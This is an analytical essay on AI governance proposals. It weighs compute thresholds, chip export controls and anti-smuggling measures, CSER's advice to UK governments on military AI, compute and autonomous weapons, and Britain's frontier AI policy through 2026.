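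Algorithmic progress weakens compute thresholds more slowly. Each year developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, and that society can prepare defences before others catch up. This is a good answer if the danger comes from a model being ahead of all others, but a weaker one if it comes from a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, which stays dangerous as it becomes cheaper to develop. Belfield wants thresholds to rise over time so that they catch only a few companies, but that would exempt older models from scrutiny just as more people could afford to build them. The time to prepare may also be short, because the best openly released Chinese models are only some months behind the American frontier.

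Some models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under 1/200 of the compute used to train GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues accept that specialised models like this need other kinds of regulation.

Developers might also split a training run across many smaller sites. In one experiment, this made training a small model 1.7 to 2.3 times slower, a delay that a determined developer might accept. Sastry and colleagues reply that such a run would still need enormous resources.

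A threshold on training compute also misses the compute used to run a finished model, known as inference. A developer can match a larger model without a larger training run by having a small model attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. This has mattered more since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. Regulators could still look for the companies with the most chips, because serving millions of users takes large data centres.

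Belfield wrote that most assessments found chip smuggling "relatively small and insignificant". That now looks doubtful. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nobody has established how many. At $50,000 a chip, even a tenth of that money would buy 24,000 chips, more than twice the size of GPT-4's computer measured in H100s.

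Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Belfield thought that self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". If China succeeds, it could also supply other countries, and the Secure Chips Agreement would no longer constrain them.

He admits that the agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier AI rules when he wrote, might resent it. He replies that existing controls shut China out, while his scheme would offer any country a way back in. This would help countries able to pass the test, but Sastry and colleagues note that poorer countries' governments tend to be the least able to supervise chips, so even an impartial test would exclude them disproportionately.

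### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The American part of Belfield's domestic regime was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a 2025 act that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law. The EU's duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP began to apply in August 2025. None of these laws makes access to chips depend on compliance.

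US export policy briefly moved closer to the Secure Chips Agreement. In its final days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which expanded controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of some advanced models. Eighteen allies and partners could import chips under an exemption, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The rule sorted countries largely by their relationship with the United States, whereas Belfield would sort them by their AI safeguards. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

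Then Washington loosened its controls on exports to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips would be refused, and had officials judge each one separately. Belfield had expected bipartisan support to keep the controls in place. They did stay in place, but a president could relax them without asking China to adopt any AI safeguards in return. Belfield's agreement was meant to offer looser controls in exchange for compliance.

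In November 2026 the United States tightened its policy again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not import. Johnson reports that the new rule requires data centres and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers, and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The checks resemble the customer reporting that Sastry and colleagues proposed. They also address a weakness in location tracking, which can show that a chip is where its export licence allows but not whether a Chinese company is using it from thousands of kilometres away.

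Congress is also considering location checks. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have safeguards against smuggling. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

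Even if the bill passes, it might not bring in timed replies. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips back in time. Belfield's proposed random audits would avoid this. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

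Belfield's proposal for an international agency has made less progress. The network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests of models, but it cannot inspect data centres or withhold chips. Two of its members have also dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes could still agree on how to test models, which is where Belfield wanted the agency to start.

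In September 2026 the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". The November chip rule came out as Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported. After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (2026) notes that he gave no details. Belfield had left China out of his agency partly because he expected it to object to the chip controls, which are still in dispute.

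## Advice to the UK and other governments, and what came of it

Belfield and his colleagues have also advised governments directly, mostly in Britain. Some of their recommendations later became policy, but this alone does not show that they influenced it. Even officials who cite a submission may have made up their minds before reading it.

### Buying military AI

In 2020 Belfield, Avin and Amritha Jayanti, a technology policy researcher, sent written evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee. They expected the Ministry of Defence to buy many systems containing machine learning (software that learns from data rather than following hand-written rules). According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence defence industrial policy*, they worried that the ministry would buy some of these systems before they were safe and secure. A few multinational companies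 dominated the field, most products were new, and developers seldom worked to the standard defence requires. The ministry might also lack staff who could tell whether a product was ready.

They thought discussions of responsible military AI concentrated too much on the operator, who may be unable to correct a fault that was there when the ministry bought the system. They therefore wanted the ministry to assess systemic risks before buying, and to hold senior officials responsible for procurement errors. They also asked for flexible purchasing standards, in case international rules on autonomous weapons changed.

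Finally, they asked for a new definition of these weapons. The ministry had used the word "autonomous" only for machines that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded nearly every weapon that worried other governments.

The committee never published a conclusion on any of this. Its inquiry ran until December 2022 and produced one letter and no report, according to UK Parliament's *Defence industrial policy* page. The ministry published a Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, parts of which the researchers had seen in draft. In a paper titled *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, including Belfield and Avin, welcomed several of the ministry's commitments that "reflect our recommendations". One was to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from military AI. Another was to say what the ministry expects of a responsible supplier, which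 is close to the subject of the 2020 evidence.

They also thought the strategy left many questions open. The ministry wanted to adopt AI "at pace" but admitted that it needed new ways to test the technology. They doubted that existing safety rules would suffice for systems that keep learning after deployment. They suggested borrowing an arrangement from the private sector in which some staff manage risks, others oversee that work, and a third group provides independent assurance. They also proposed a panel on extreme risks and offered to support it.

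This is the best evidence that CSER researchers influenced British policy, because commenting on drafts gave them a chance to change the text. But it is their own account, and they do not say which passages changed after they commented. The strategy also did not settle who was in charge of defence AI. In January 2025 a member of the Defence Committee told the Commons that leadership and responsibility were still unclear, according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The committee could not establish where the ministry's AI centre was based.

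### Two broader consultations

CSER also responded to the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which led to the EU's AI Act. The white paper had already proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and the Commission received more than 1,200 responses. The Act's existence is therefore very weak evidence that any one respondent influenced it.

In July 2021 the UK government asked for advice on a national resilience strategy. CSER researchers, including Belfield, replied that September with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021). They wanted the government to name extreme risks as a priority in the strategy's opening vision, and to study how separate hazards, such as food shortages and wars, could make each other worse. They also suggested citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks mattered most.

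In their submission, the researchers praised the government's new National AI Strategy, in which ministers had promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what people can do but does not share their goals. The government had published the strategy five days earlier, so the submission cannot have caused that promise, although earlier conversations might have.

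Maas and colleagues reported a clearer success, the creation of an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, which CSER researchers had proposed. But such a group needs only some willing MPs and peers, whereas most of the researchers' other requests needed money or new law.

### Compute for universities, oversight for companies

In 2022, the government was reviewing Britain's compute needs. *Future of compute review*, written by a group of AI governance experts from academia, industry and government, recommended giving academics more compute, especially those working on safety and socially useful applications. Companies had far more compute than academics, which let them decide what the field worked on and left few outsiders able to check their results. The paper also recommended that the government monitor compute in tiers, with the most scrutiny for the largest users.

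The UK's Future of Compute Review, published in 2023, recommended an AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computers for researchers, but offered much less on monitoring. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues called this "a significant missed opportunity" in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. The review had acknowledged that AI using a lot of compute posed "novel risks", but only in one short paragraph with no recommendations. Belfield did not sign the response, but Avin signed for CSER, alongside people from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a think tank on extreme risks), the Centre for the Governance of AI and OpenAI.

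The response made four proposals:

- Researchers who wanted a large share of the new public compute would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or let outsiders examine their systems.
- AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary trial could come first.
- Companies that rent out compute would check who their biggest customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
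- The Research Resource would give academics access to companies' frontier models as well as to chips, since studying an existing model is often a more direct way to scrutinise it than building another.

The government did build the Research Resource, but in August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including money for the resource and a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never funded them. It revived the Edinburgh supercomputer the following year. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers promised up to £2 billion by 2030, over half of it to make the Research Resource twenty times as powerful. They also reserved some of the resource's capacity for the AI Security Institute.

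Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that is part of the resource, has 5,400 Nvidia superchips (Hazell 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). If each performs about as well as an H100 at 40% of its peak, the whole machine would need about three and a half months for a training run the size of GPT-4's. This much computing power would be very useful to a university but is far from enough to compete with the leading companies.

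The other three proposals, and the conditions on access, have fared worse. When ministers allocate public compute, they favour national priorities, ambitious projects and credible plans, but their published principles do not require a safety review for larger allocations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would put data centres under tougher security rules and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not make their owners check what customers were doing. Whittlestone and colleagues had criticised the 2023 review for much the same omission. Access to frontier models before release has gone mainly to the AI Security Institute, by agreement with the companies.

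### A national cloud and "BritGPT"

In 2023, Belfield proposed spending £11 billion on a national cloud and a public language model, "BritGPT", through Labour for the Long Term, a group that campaigns within the Labour Party on long-term issues. The cloud would give Britain its own computing capacity, and the model would make the country less dependent on foreign AI companies.

An episode in June 2026 showed why a country might want this. The US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone, including British firms that had begun building on them. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls the episode "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event", although the restriction was temporary.

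The government has since spent more. Hazell lists a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware (including a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030), another £750 million for Edinburgh and a £500 million fund for British AI companies. These total about £2.4 billion, roughly a fifth of Belfield's £11 billion, and some of that money was already in the 2025 roadmap. The nearest thing to BritGPT is Lumen Sovereign, a coding model that a company called Cosine is training with the fund's support. It is a private product for a particular job, whereas Belfield wanted a public one.

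Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain have enough domestic capacity to run the AI services it cannot do without, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and joint projects with other middle-sized powers. It argues against trying to out-build the United States or China, because money is short, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular.

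The figures support this view. The largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to compute in 2025, around twenty times Belfield's entire budget. Britain would also have to keep paying to stay near the frontier, since AI chips become outdated within a few years. A national cloud would not have prevented the shutdown in June, because an American company can withdraw its model whoever owns the data centre. To avoid that risk, Britain would need either its own model or one with public weights, and the best public-weight models are Chinese.

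This last point weakens the case for the cloud more than the case for BritGPT. But a British frontier model would add another competitor to the race that Belfield worries about in other work. By 2024 he was proposing that allies build frontier models together, which is closer to Chatham House's preference for pooling resources, although he wanted the United States to lead. Unless Britain expects to lose access to American models for long periods, a modest capacity to run openly available ones looks like better value than spending £11 billion to try to keep up.

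### The Lords inquiry on autonomous weapons

In June 2023 Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at CSER, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. Yusef also worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the evidence did not reflect CSER's views alone. Laura Nolan, who had left Google over Project Maven, testified at the same session.

Yusef objected to the government's promise of "context-appropriate" human involvement in the use of weapons because it left open which contexts counted, who would decide and how anyone could check. Yusef wanted a treaty that required "meaningful human control" and banned weapons that select people as targets. It would still allow existing missile defences.

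Much of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) concerned human errors made long before a battle. People choose and label the data a weapon's software learns from, and they set the boundary at which it treats something as a target. If they move that boundary slightly, the software may miss an enemy or fail to recognise a child. Two people could each report 80% accuracy and mean different things by it. Software that updates itself is also a problem, because after enough changes the weapon is no longer the one whose legality the government reviewed.

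Lord Houghton complained that the witnesses wanted to add complexity instead of helping the committee make progress, and he pressed them to agree that Britain should "proceed with caution". When Lord Hamilton asked whether a treaty would be viable without Russia, Yusef said it would, because laws set a standard even for those who break them.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It asked the government to ensure meaningful human control, train operators properly, and decide how much a weapon could change before it needed a new legal review. These recommendations were consistent with Yusef's views. The committee also wanted the government to adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons without delay, although Yusef had warned that requiring an agreed definition first could hold up a treaty.

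Ministers accepted the principle of human control and the need for training. They refused to define autonomous weapons because they feared campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). They also promised "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". This wording combines the phrase Yusef preferred with the one Yusef had called too vague.

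The ministry reasonably argued that air defences may need more autonomy than a weapon used in a city. But a government can define a weapon without agreeing to ban it, and the committee's definitions did not include a ban. Without a definition, it is harder to tell which weapons the government's promises cover. Britain had no definition in 2024, four years after Belfield, Jayanti and Avin had asked for a better one.

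Peers discussed the subject again in April 2024. One pointed out that the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit had not covered defence, and called for an international ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

### Frontier AI law in 2026

Britain still does not require companies to report large training runs, more than three years after Avin and his co-signatories suggested it. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to legislate for the few companies building frontier AI, but a year into government it had produced no bill, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one either. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government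 could not agree on how far its rules should go.

That month ministers tried a narrower approach by amending the cyber security bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, they presented the amendment as a way to learn from AI-related cyber incidents and prevent more of them, with details to follow in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would go much further, so that if an energy company used an AI model, for example, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier, inspect it and order tests.

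Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine these powers, and that Britain cannot risk deterring foreign developers. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else must have caused those delays.

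The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). It still depends on companies to let it test their models. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government cannot demand access to a model, require developers to report incidents or stop a dangerous release. The voluntary trial of reporting that the 2023 response proposed as a first step would also have depended on companies' cooperation, which is presumably why its signatories suggested licences as well.

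The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its principles would include openness about risks and independent checks on developers, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He has also promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported in December that the government would seek the agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home.

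### Did the advice change policy?

The Research Resource is the clearest case of the government doing what CSER researchers and their allies had asked. But it is a poor test of their influence, because academics wanted more compute for themselves and ministers could present it as an investment in growth. Whittlestone and colleagues claim only that several of them had supported the idea. The government has not adopted the distinctive part of their advice, which was to monitor large users of compute and large training runs.

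The AI Security Institute does some of what the 2022 submission recommended, since it gives the government its own information about dangerous models. But the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would probably have pushed ministers towards something similar even without the submission.

The Lords committee at least had contact with CSER. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) page records the committee's visit to Cambridge, and its chair told Yusef that members had met CSER's researchers there. However, Yusef's session was the twelfth, and three witnesses spoke at it, so peers could have heard the same points from many other people.

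The Defence AI Strategy is a more promising case, because few people outside this field were asking the military to plan for existential risks. But the government had already shown interest in these risks in its National AI Strategy nine months earlier, so some officials may have needed no persuading. Comparing dated drafts of the defence strategy with the researchers' comments could show whether the wording changed after they gave their advice.
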